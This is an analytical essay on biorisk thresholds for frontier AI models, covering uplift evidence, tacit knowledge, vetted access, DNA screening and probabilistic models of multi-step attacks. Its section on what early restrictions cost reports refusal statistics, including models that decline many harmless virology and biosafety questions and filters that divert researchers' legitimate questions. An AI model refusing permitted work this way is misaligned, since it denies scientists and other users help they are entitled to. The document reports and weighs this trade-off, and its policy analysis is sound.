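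Precautionary activation follows the second rule. For example, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to biological requests, reports that Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its threshold but applied precautionary safeguards to both. Someone who would act only on demonstrated uplift would ask what drawbacks those safeguards had and what evidence justified them.

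### Marginal risk as an argument

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in detail. It argues that claiming a model increases biological risk requires a sound threat model, meaning an account of how the model would lead to harm, and a reliable way to test that account. It reviews the public literature and concludes that it falls short on both.

The most common threat model at the time was that chatbots would give people dangerous information. But a person with bad intentions must complete many stages to carry out an attack, and information helps mainly with the early ones. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages.

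Proponents of this approach also insisted on comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet. In one early study, groups of students used chatbots to explore how to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no internet-only comparison group. RAND and OpenAI included one in their own studies, and neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups with and without AI.

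The other threat model concerned biological design tools. These still underperformed in unexpected ways, even at the core tasks their makers had built them for. They also needed skilled users, and good data for improving them was expensive and scattered. Peppin and colleagues nevertheless thought that assessments should concentrate on models built for biology and not on every general-purpose model. They warned that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk. (Several of them worked at Cohere or Mistral, companies that develop language models.)

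Peppin and colleagues were writing in December 2024, and the studies they reviewed had tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and similar models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The second claim is about marginal risk, in the terms that Peppin and colleagues asked for. If it is right, people who want demonstrated uplift should agree that the model needs restrictions.

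It is unclear whether Anthropic has demonstrated uplift. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists probing by experts, automated tests and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. These are evidence of what the model knows and how well it plans, but none of them tested whether people could do more in a laboratory with its help. Someone who insists on demonstrated uplift could therefore still object that the evidence is incomplete. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced a preprint about how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, so the objection has lasted beyond the models that first prompted it.

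The line between chatbots and specialised tools has held up less well. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design software and sent its designs to outside laboratories. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. The company has also previewed a standard that lets its models operate laboratory equipment. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues thought risk was unlikely from language models that lacked specialised biological abilities and could not act on later stages of the chain. Their conclusion doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can run design tools and laboratory machines.

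The baseline has moved too, and this helps the other side. Marshall and colleagues put high-risk biological requests to 52 models, and no open-weight model refused even half of them. If a free model already gives an answer, a company that blocks the same answer achieves little. The restriction matters to the extent that the company's model is better than the free ones. (The study recorded whether a reply contained what the user had asked for, and not whether it was right, so it can't say how much better.)

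The biggest problem with this position is how long the evidence takes. Marshall and colleagues describe studies of real-world uplift as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. In November 2026, researchers were still arguing about why a trial of mid-2025 models had found no significant overall uplift. If a rule requires results like these, decisions about a model will often come after its successors are already in use. That delay may be tolerable for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the case for waiting is much weaker for open-weight models.

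### Tacit knowledge

Much of what a working biologist knows is tacit, which is also a positive reason to expect uplift to be small, at least for people without training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich von Hayek, who wrote about buyers and sellers acting on local understanding that they can't fully put into words, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on know-how passed on through tradition and practice. If most people can't make a weapon because they lack this kind of skill, a machine that produces excellent text may not help them much.

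Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the case from the history of weapons programmes. A Soviet institute designed two biological weapons and sent them to other sites for production, along with samples and extensive written protocols. The professional staff there still could not make the weapons until the designers came to help. At one plant, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. Visiting scientists filled gaps in the local staff's knowledge by working beside them, and adapting the process to the plant required a further three years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original design.

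Part of the trouble was that a protocol describes what worked in one place. Another site has different water, equipment, supplies and people, and its staff have to work out which of the differences matter. Whoever wrote the protocol has never worked there and can't tell them.

The other part is how people acquire skill. Individuals hold some of it without knowing. A scientist may have a habit that turns out to be essential, and a colleague may pick it up over months of working alongside them, possibly without either of them noticing. Teams also hold skill, because a group that has worked together for years knows more than its members do separately, and that shared knowledge tends to disappear when the group breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds a further kind in how an organisation arranges its work. Covert programmes do badly at building skill because they usually start with little relevant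 expertise, and the secrecy that protects them also stops their members from learning from one another.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. She gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had about $1 billion and a staff of doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its attempt at a biological attack harmed nobody.

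Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users must already know enough to tell good advice from bad, even if an AI model can give instructions one step at a time and help when something goes wrong. AI-generated instructions have contained serious errors, which a beginner can't spot. Even correct instructions don't supply the skill to carry them out or adjust them to local conditions. Experts can make better use of the advice, but they too have to check it by experiment. And a person who made a dangerous agent would not yet have a weapon, because that takes several more kinds of expertise and an organisation able to combine them.

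In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the argument from tacit knowledge lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They say that people learn basic laboratory work in weeks, while expert judgement takes years but may not be necessary for every dangerous outcome. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025), at RAND, argue that much supposedly tacit knowledge breaks down into parts that a model can put into words, and that safety assessments relying on it as a barrier give false comfort.

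None of these cases settles the matter. The Soviet cases involved industrial production for an army, decades before language models existed. They show that professionals with detailed protocols can fail, but not that a small group with more modest aims would need everything the Soviet plants needed. Aum Shinrikyo is only one group, and possibly an unusually incompetent one.

The claim about bad advice is also weakening. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models' wrong answers, as well as participants' inexperience, had held people back in the 2025 trial, and that newer models no longer make several of those mistakes.

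On the other side, Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance they got, but nobody tried to follow it. Jia and colleagues show that very many people learn basic techniques, mostly in courses with teachers, which isn't the same as a beginner putting a whole project together alone. They concede, in a passage Turner (2026) quotes in *October 2026 links*, that basic skills do not immediately equip anyone to develop a weapon. They also leave the effect of AI to a later article.

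That omission matters because their argument is more about the existing danger than about uplift from AI. If people could always learn the basic skills in a few weeks, the world was already less safe than believers in tacit knowledge supposed, and AI did not cause that. A model adds risk mainly when it supplies something that was scarce before, and by SecureBio's own account the scarce thing is expert judgement. A threshold should therefore depend on how much expert judgement a model can provide to someone who lacks it, which neither the history nor the conversations measured.

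Both sides expect the barrier to change. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, could eventually make expertise transferable. She adds that experts must still calibrate today's automated laboratories for each new kind of work.

### What early restrictions cost

If the evidence of danger is disputed, the drawbacks of acting on it should be examined just as closely. The best figures on those drawbacks are for refusals. SecureBio's BioTIER test consists of 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse to the general public and 144 harmless questions that it should answer. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. A few, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.20, answered between 95 and 98 per cent. Nearly all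 the models that fell well below that range were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded ones.

Later results, from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), make the trade-off plainer.

| Model | High-risk requests refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29 | about 99% | 37.3% |
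| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5 | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |

In late October, then, Opus 5.5 was refusing about 90 of the 144 harmless questions. Its refusal rate across biology as a whole could be much lower, because SecureBio deliberately filled the harmless set with questions on sensitive subjects, such as virology and biosafety, to test whether models could distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues found that refusals clustered in those subjects for the two models that had refused the most harmless questions in their own study.

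Some of the unnecessary refusals that people blame on early thresholds come from crude filters, and these refusals can be reduced. Within a week, Opus 5.5 was answering 50 per cent more of the harmless questions, with almost no change in how many high-risk requests it refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 per cent of high-risk requests to 73.5 per cent, while its score on the harmless ones moved by no more than about two points.

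Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with a crude filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a weaker model. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Other users therefore got Fable 5 sooner, but biologists had to use the weaker model for most of their questions. The August update let through most ordinary health and educational questions, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic itself said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

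*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) compares several models' responses to a question about a laboratory method used in clinical research, as judged by an expert molecular biologist. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The best two answers, each graded at 85 per cent, came from open-weight models, ahead of Opus 5 at 75 per cent. The comparison used only one question and one judge. Still, if legitimate scientists get used to taking their questions to open-weight models, the companies with the strictest safeguards will see less of how people use AI in biology.

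Nobody has a good estimate of how much is lost when medical research is delayed, but the protein results give some indication. At a success rate of one in two, a laboratory has to test about two designs to find one that works, instead of the usual seven to ten. However, Anthropic chose the demonstration, and finding a molecule that binds to its target is only the first step towards many drugs. A faster start does not shorten the years of trials that follow. Some of the lost work would also have helped protect against biological threats, since people who develop vaccines and treatments ask many of the questions that filters catch. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that what AI can do for biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

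Finally, if a model blocks harmless questions, its users may conclude that the warnings behind the blocks are silly too, and pay less attention to a later warning that deserves it. The evidence for this is anecdotal. Constantin reported that Fable's refusals had become a running joke, and one observer complained that even after the update it "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related criticism of governments. She says they exaggerated the threat and so spent heavily on ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

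### Vetted access

Most of these burdens fall on people whom a company could in principle identify. Vetted access means checking who someone is and what they work on, then giving them a version of the model with looser safeguards. Marshall and colleagues propose that the model answer harmless biological requests from everyone, but answer requests about dual-use work, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse, only from verified researchers. It would refuse a narrow set of the most dangerous requests from nearly everyone. If vetting works, a developer can set an early threshold without shutting out the scientists who would lose most from it.

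Anthropic's version is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, while its other restrictions remain. When version 5.1 came out, the programme had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being, so the credits would not give them access to Mythos.

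Widening the programme would help, but many legitimate users will never fit it easily. A student, a doctor with an unusual case or a scientist at a small institute abroad may have no organisation that can vouch for them. Vetting also gives the vetters, at present one company and one government, considerable power over who gets to do advanced biology.

Credentials also don't reveal intentions. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Vetting can confirm that someone is a virologist, but it is much harder to establish what they plan to do.

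Vetted access is a good answer to the drawbacks of the lower threshold, CB-1, but a much weaker one at the upper threshold, CB-2. CB-1 concerns people with basic training. A qualified scientist already has most of what they lack, so giving the scientist access adds little risk. CB-2 concerns skilled, well-resourced teams that lack a few world-class specialists. Such a team may have excellent credentials, and if those who stress the importance of tacit knowledge are right, its members could make the best use of a model's advice. A company would therefore have to judge projects and purposes as well as people.

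## The case for relying on physical controls and public defences

A company can vet only its own customers. Someone it turns away can try another company, download an open-weight model or wait for a better one. Some people conclude that a threshold on AI models can only delay misuse. They would put the strictest controls on the materials a weapon requires, and strengthen society's ability to withstand an outbreak.

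The Frontier Model Forum calls such measures societal safeguards, because they operate outside the model and the service that delivers it. They work whichever model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none. For example, a DNA supplier can turn down a dangerous order without knowing whether a chatbot helped to write it.

Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI added no risk. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, starts from the danger already posed by natural disease, laboratory accidents and older kinds of misuse. COVID-19 alone caused at least seven million reported deaths and cost the world economy an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output. The report argues that this danger is rising, partly because people are moving into places where they meet more wild animals, and partly because more countries are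 building high-containment laboratories.

Faster vaccine development helps in the next ordinary pandemic, whereas an early threshold helps only if the model is dangerous. People who disagree about uplift can therefore agree to fund vaccine development. The case for funding it also depends much less on *p*, the chance of catastrophe, which weakens the argument for stopping early because it cannot be measured.

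### From the DNA order to the vaccine

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers instead of making it. Under a screening rule, the supplier checks the order for sequences of concern and verifies the customer's identity and that they have a legitimate use for the DNA. The supplier can assess a specific order with a name and address attached, while an AI company often has to assess a question that thousands of students might also ask.

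Laboratory oversight covers what people do once they have their materials. The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research does not cover much of the work done privately. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose safety requirements for every laboratory, based on the risk of its work. These would also apply to cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

The remaining layers assume that someone has got past the earlier ones. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days (an illustrative figure), officials who notice an outbreak fifteen days sooner have an eighth as many cases to deal with. The Harvard report recommends monitoring wastewater across the United States and using sequencing that can detect a germ nobody was looking for. A dedicated fund would pay for this over several years and release extra money automatically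 in an emergency, much like the triggers Panjabi wants governments to agree in advance.

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. A workshop at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory treated detection and attribution as central to deterrence, because most people expect a biological attack to be covert (Center for Global Security Research, 2026). An attacker who expects to be traced has more reason to hold back.

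Protective equipment provides a defence during the weeks or months between noticing an outbreak and having a treatment for it. A good respirator can protect a nurse from an airborne germ that nobody has identified, if the hospital has enough of them. Vaccines and treatments come later but can do more. To speed them up, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses before any outbreak, and requiring major hospitals to keep staff and contracts for clinical trials ready. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, similar to the arrangement under which US airlines commit aircraft to the military.

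Harvard's name for the whole arrangement is deterrence by resilience. Traditional deterrence works by punishment, or by denial, which keeps an adversary from getting a weapon or from achieving anything with it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think neither is sufficient in biology, because an attack may be ambiguous, investigators may be slow to trace it, and the attacker may be a group rather than a state. A country that spots outbreaks early and recovers quickly leaves an attacker less to hope for, even if nobody ever learns who was responsible. (Denial already includes stopping an adversary from achieving its aims, so part of this is an old idea under a new name.)

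### Lone attackers and states

How much this deters an attack depends on the attacker. A RAND report of August 2026, led by Steph Guerra, sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources up to a state whose science nearly matches America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND team found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Lone attackers with little training may fail if they can't get information and materials, but ideologically driven groups are hard to deter. State programmes are hard to block but easier to deter, because states have more to lose.

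RAND therefore proposes nine defences instead of one. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) groups them by purpose: controlling access to information, disrupting access to materials, spotting signs of misuse and deterring people from trying. DNA screening works mainly against lone attackers, and attribution works mainly against states. Some of the defences depend on organisations sharing what they know, because an AI company, a DNA supplier and a government agency might each hold a warning sign that seems insignificant until someone combines all three.

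Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that states able to make biological weapons have mostly chosen not to, because they feared condemnation or the disease spreading back to them. The people most willing to use such weapons have generally been the least able to make them. On this account, AI is dangerous because it could give that ability to people who are not held back by these fears. Lone attackers and small groups are therefore the main new problem, and material controls work best against them.

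A group with a state's resources and no concern for the consequences would be hard both to block and to deter. The defences that still help against such a group are mostly those that limit an outbreak after it begins. RAND's report gives these less attention, concentrating on preventing a release and treating public health preparedness as a way to deter one. It also considers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, which would mean some 70 million deaths based on COVID-19's reported toll. Harvard's wider scope is more useful here, since detection and vaccines can help even when the attacker could not be deterred.

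Both reports also support controls on AI. RAND's list includes tiered access to sensitive biological data, which would let verified scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. The Harvard report recommends federal requirements, including testing before release, for models that pass set levels of computing power and biological capability. It also recommends international guardrails for AI in biology, but advises scepticism about how well they will work.

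### Who has to screen, and who pays for defence

American policy on DNA synthesis screening has moved from voluntary practice towards law, but it is not yet law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the executive branch now has a screening system for federally funded science, and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

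The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules requiring suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers. The bill covers anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to customers in the United States. Auditors would check compliance, partly by placing test orders at random intervals, and a court could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual or $750,000 on a company. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

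The bill describes screening as "a stopgap" while the government works out a broader strategy, and gives the White House 90 days to review federal oversight of biological risks and plan improvements. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) calls that review a practical first step because the country still lacks clear and accountable oversight.

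The industry is not opposing the bill. Senator Tom Cotton's office lists the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among its supporters, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says many leading American firms already meet its standards. Firms that already pay for screening have an interest in making their rivals pay too. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* mentions two other bills, one on technical standards for accurate screening and one that, like Cotton's, would make screening mandatory. Congress was still considering the Cotton bill in October, according to a *Science* article that Turner quotes. The article also criticises the debate for neglecting crops and livestock.

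Britain has had voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers since October 2024. Turner reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has asked the new British government to make screening mandatory. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law could spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. But she lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

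Britain has been quicker to spend on the later layers. On October 24, 2026, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will begin with early detection and speeding up vaccines and treatments. OpenAI has promised £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million, but Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that these contributions are credits and access to models, not cash. The credits will pay for computation, but the money for scientists and experiments will have to come from other sources, and the government hopes philanthropists will contribute.

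Britain's £100 million AI biosecurity lab is part of a package of about £600 million to protect against AI's risks to health and security, according to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The same article reports that the package includes £65 million for developing countermeasures against pathogens. Separately, Britain is investing £1 billion in a *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Protective equipment falls under a much smaller scheme, the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers* competition, which offered up to £2 million in total for detection, medicines and protective systems.

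The lab also complicates the argument over thresholds, because its researchers will need the highly capable biology models that thresholds restrict. They would lose access to those models if a threshold made a company halt development, but could still use them if it only made the company limit general access while admitting vetted defenders.

### Slow and incomplete

The obvious objection is that few of these layers are finished. Screening coverage is incomplete, the American bill has stalled, and the British lab is six weeks old. RAND estimates that several of its nine defences would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. AI could advance a great deal in that time, given that ChatGPT was released only four years ago.

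Scharfman and Strahle (2026), who support building these defences, acknowledge in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI help in the laboratory may improve as quickly as computing does, while factories, air filters and stockpiles do not. They also say that the teams to do the work don't exist yet. In a passage Turner quotes, Strahle says that fewer than 200 people work full time on the most extreme biological risks. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers have done a good deal to test AI models for biological danger but much less to work out practical measures against it.

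Some of the delay is organisational rather than scientific. The Livermore workshop concluded that the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available, but that nobody has combined them into a working system. Money can speed up that work, and more is arriving. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has committed over $250 million to biosecurity this year, compared with $65 million in 2025. Running clinical trials and building factories will still take time, regardless of funding.

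Supporters of physical controls and public defences reply that an incomplete layer still stops some attackers, and that AI thresholds are incomplete too. A screening rule also keeps its value when a new model comes out or a company relaxes its policy. These are good reasons to start building the layers now. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026), Guerra urges governments to have them in place before AI's ability to help make weapons is beyond dispute. But these arguments give little reason to relax a threshold now, because a defence that won't be ready until 2030 can't protect people from a model released next spring.

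### How strong defences would move the threshold

The formula for expected harm (yearly attempts *N*, times chance of success *P*, times harm *h*) can show how much difference good defences would make. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> and *P*<sub>1</sub> be the values of *P* without and with the model, if there were no physical controls. Then add *s*, the share of those successes that would still get past physical controls, and *r*, the share of the harm that remains after the public response. The harm the model adds is

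$$\Delta H = N \times (P_1 - P_0) \times s \times r \times h$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one attempted biological attack a decade, a successful attack kills a million people, and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Without defences, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. If physical controls stop three in four attacks that would otherwise succeed, and public defences halve the deaths from the rest, the model adds 250. Anyone who would have accepted 2,000 expected deaths a year without defences could now accept a model that raised the chance of success, before counting defences, by sixteen percentage points instead of two.

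The danger line would then be further away, so a developer could set a later threshold and keep the same margin. Physical controls move the line directly, because they make an attack less likely to succeed. A better response to an outbreak moves the line only when it prevents mass casualties entirely. Otherwise it makes a catastrophe smaller, so setting the threshold wrong would do less harm.

The lower thresholds, CB-1 and OpenAI's High, would move furthest, because material controls work best against novices. If a well-resourced team of the kind CB-2 covers could always get past the physical controls, *s* would be 1 and the added deaths in the example would fall only to 1,000. A country with excellent screening and mediocre hospitals might therefore have good reason to relax the lower threshold but almost none to relax the upper one.

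Multiplying the odds of getting past each layer also assumes that the layers fail independently. Three layers that each stop half of all attempts let through one in eight if their failures are unrelated, but one in two if the same attempts get past all three. RAND's finding that different attackers call for different defences suggests that the layers will often fail against the same attackers, because whatever makes an attacker hard to stop at one layer may also help them get past the next.

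Still, people can learn something about *s* and *r* without an attack, which they can't do for the danger line. The random test orders in the Senate bill would show how often suppliers catch the orders they should, and every natural outbreak shows how quickly a country responds. A regulator could make a later AI threshold conditional on those results. It would have to bring the threshold forward again if the results got worse, for instance because a government had stopped paying for wastewater monitoring.

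## How partial help with several barriers adds up

An attacker has to get past every barrier to entry, and a model might lower several of them without removing any. People who disagree about thresholds disagree first about whether such partial help matters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) read Peppin and colleagues as holding that a biological design tool adds meaningfully to real-world risk only if the tool by itself affects the chain of steps leading to an attack. Qureshi and colleagues think it is enough for a tool to make several of the steps easier. They judged that ESM3, a protein design model with a version anyone can download, might help with four of the seven steps in a standard account of an attack, though they call these judgements subjective.

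### Five steps

In the formula for expected harm (yearly attempts *N*, times chance of success *P*, times harm *h*), Anterola and colleagues break *P* into steps:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Each *p* is the chance that someone who has completed all the earlier steps will also complete that one, so the formula is exact even if the steps are related.

If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 0.2 chance of succeeding at each (an invented figure), the chance of completing all five is 1 in 3,125. A model that makes success certain at only one step raises the overall chance fivefold, to 1 in 625. A model that raises the chance at every step from 0.2 to 0.3 adds more risk. It raises the overall chance 7.6 times, to about 1 in 412, even though its user is still more likely to fail than succeed at each step.

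Now suppose one of the five steps has a chance of only 1 in 10,000. With the other four at 0.3, the overall chance is less than one in a million. Even if a model made the other four certain, the overall chance would be only 1 in 10,000, because a product of probabilities can't exceed the smallest of them. The sceptics' best argument is therefore that while any one step stays near zero, help with the others changes little. Anterola and colleagues accept this logic but say it offers only temporary reassurance, since AI may start to affect the steps that now hold attackers back.

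A large multiple of a tiny risk may still be tiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If there is one attempt a decade and a success kills a million people (both figures invented), raising the chance of success at each of the five steps from 0.2 to 0.3 raises expected deaths from 32 a year to 243. With one attempt a century, they rise from about 3 a year to about 24.

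AI could also change the number of attempts. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplied estimates together to model epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups. If AI passed two thresholds of practical help that Righetti defines, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, before any new safeguards. Righetti also tested how changes in the inputs would affect expected deaths, from a baseline of about 2,000 a year. Greater skill among science graduates alone raised the figure to less than 10,000, and greater willingness to attack alone raised it to less than 33,000, but both together raised it to more than 100,000. Skill and willingness may well rise together, because people are more willing to try something they expect to work.

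### Other routes and shared skill

Some steps have more than one way through. If either of two independent routes will do, and each works with a chance of 0.2, an attacker fails only when both fail:

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.2) = 0.36$$

Having a second route at one of the five steps raises the chance of passing that step from 0.2 to 0.36, and the overall chance from 1 in 3,125 to 1 in 1,736. Anterola and colleagues warn that a calculation with only one route through such a step understates the danger. A near-zero chance of passing a step is therefore reassuring only if there is no way around that step. But 0.36 is right only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons. If the same missing skill blocks both, the second adds little, and if they always fail together, the chance of passing the step stays at 0.2.

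Skill that carries over from one step to the next has a much bigger effect. Suppose that of 100 attackers, 20 are skilled and have a 0.8 chance of completing each step, while the other 80 have a 0.05 chance. If all 100 tried any one step, a fifth of them would complete it, just as before. But about a third of the skilled attackers would get through all five steps, so the overall chance is about 1 in 15, roughly 200 times as high as 1 in 3,125. The formula still holds, because most of those who complete the first step are skilled and will probably complete the second. An analyst who tested each step on a fresh group and multiplied the averages would wrongly get 1 in 3,125. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker.

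The effect of a model therefore depends heavily on whom it helps. In this example, tripling the unskilled attackers' chance at every step multiplies their chance of finishing by 243 but barely changes the total, because they still almost never finish. Raising the skilled attackers' chance at every step from 0.8 to 0.9 nearly doubles the total. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with missing rungs. If a model supplies a few of them, a well-equipped laboratory may reach the top while a novice remains far below it.

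AI help that reduces the number of steps in an attack can change who is most likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modelled a world with a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. When an attack took many steps, the likeliest attacker was a powerful one, even though weak actors were far more numerous. As the number of steps fell, a weak attacker quickly became more likely than a powerful one. If AI makes success at a step certain, that step no longer lowers the overall chance of success, which has the same effect as removing it.

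### What a test of complete help can miss

One way to set a threshold is to test whether a model can help someone carry out an attack from start to finish. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) requires material uplift across the main parts of an attack, and requires that this help lead to success at a stated frequency. Such a rule will seldom restrict a harmless model, but it can easily overlook partial help.

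If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.2 to 0.3, a person using it is 7.6 times as likely to complete all five. But in a trial with 100 people using the model and 100 working without it, the most likely result is that nobody in either group finishes. The chance that nobody finishes is 78 per cent in the first group and 97 per cent in the second.

Testing the steps one at a time is better but may not be enough. At any single step, about 30 people in 100 would succeed with the model and 20 in 100 without it, a difference that falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Five separate trials could each show no significant effect. If evaluators used different people for each step and pooled the results, they would have 150 successes in 500 with the model and 100 in 500 without it, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. To detect partial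 help, evaluators need to combine evidence across steps before concluding that a model has had no effect.

Meta's framework of February 2025 set an even stricter condition. A model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model" (quoted in Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). If several models would each have been enough, none of them meets that condition. The paper gives the example of someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

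The help may also come from more than one tool. Suppose one model doubles the chance of success at two steps and another doubles it at two different steps. Each model alone multiplies the overall chance by four, and using both multiplies it by sixteen. In 2025 guidance, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to consider biological capabilities together. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that combining AI agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testers would not readily see in either alone.

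SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that dangerous capability in biology will probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than at a single clear line. A developer can still set a threshold on that spectrum, but has to base it on the combined effect of many partial gains, because there may be no moment when a model first becomes able to do the whole job.

### Comparing each model with the last

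Partial gains can also accumulate from one model to the next, as in the "shifting goalpost" problem. Suppose ten successive models each raise the overall chance of success by 20 per cent, and the developer tolerates rises of up to 25 per cent over the previous model. All ten pass, and by the tenth the chance is 6.2 times what it was at the start. In the five-step example, a single step's chance of 0.2 can rise at most fivefold, so an increase that large must have come from more than one barrier.

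Each model also adds more risk than the one before it. The first adds a fifth of the original risk, and the tenth adds slightly more than the entire original risk.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warn of such a build-up across the industry. For open-weight releases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with a developer's own earlier releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

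Companies can have good reasons to compare a model with what is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model adds very little risk if it only does what cheap, accessible tools can already do. It also says that most evaluations still do not include this comparison systematically, and that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model could cause later.

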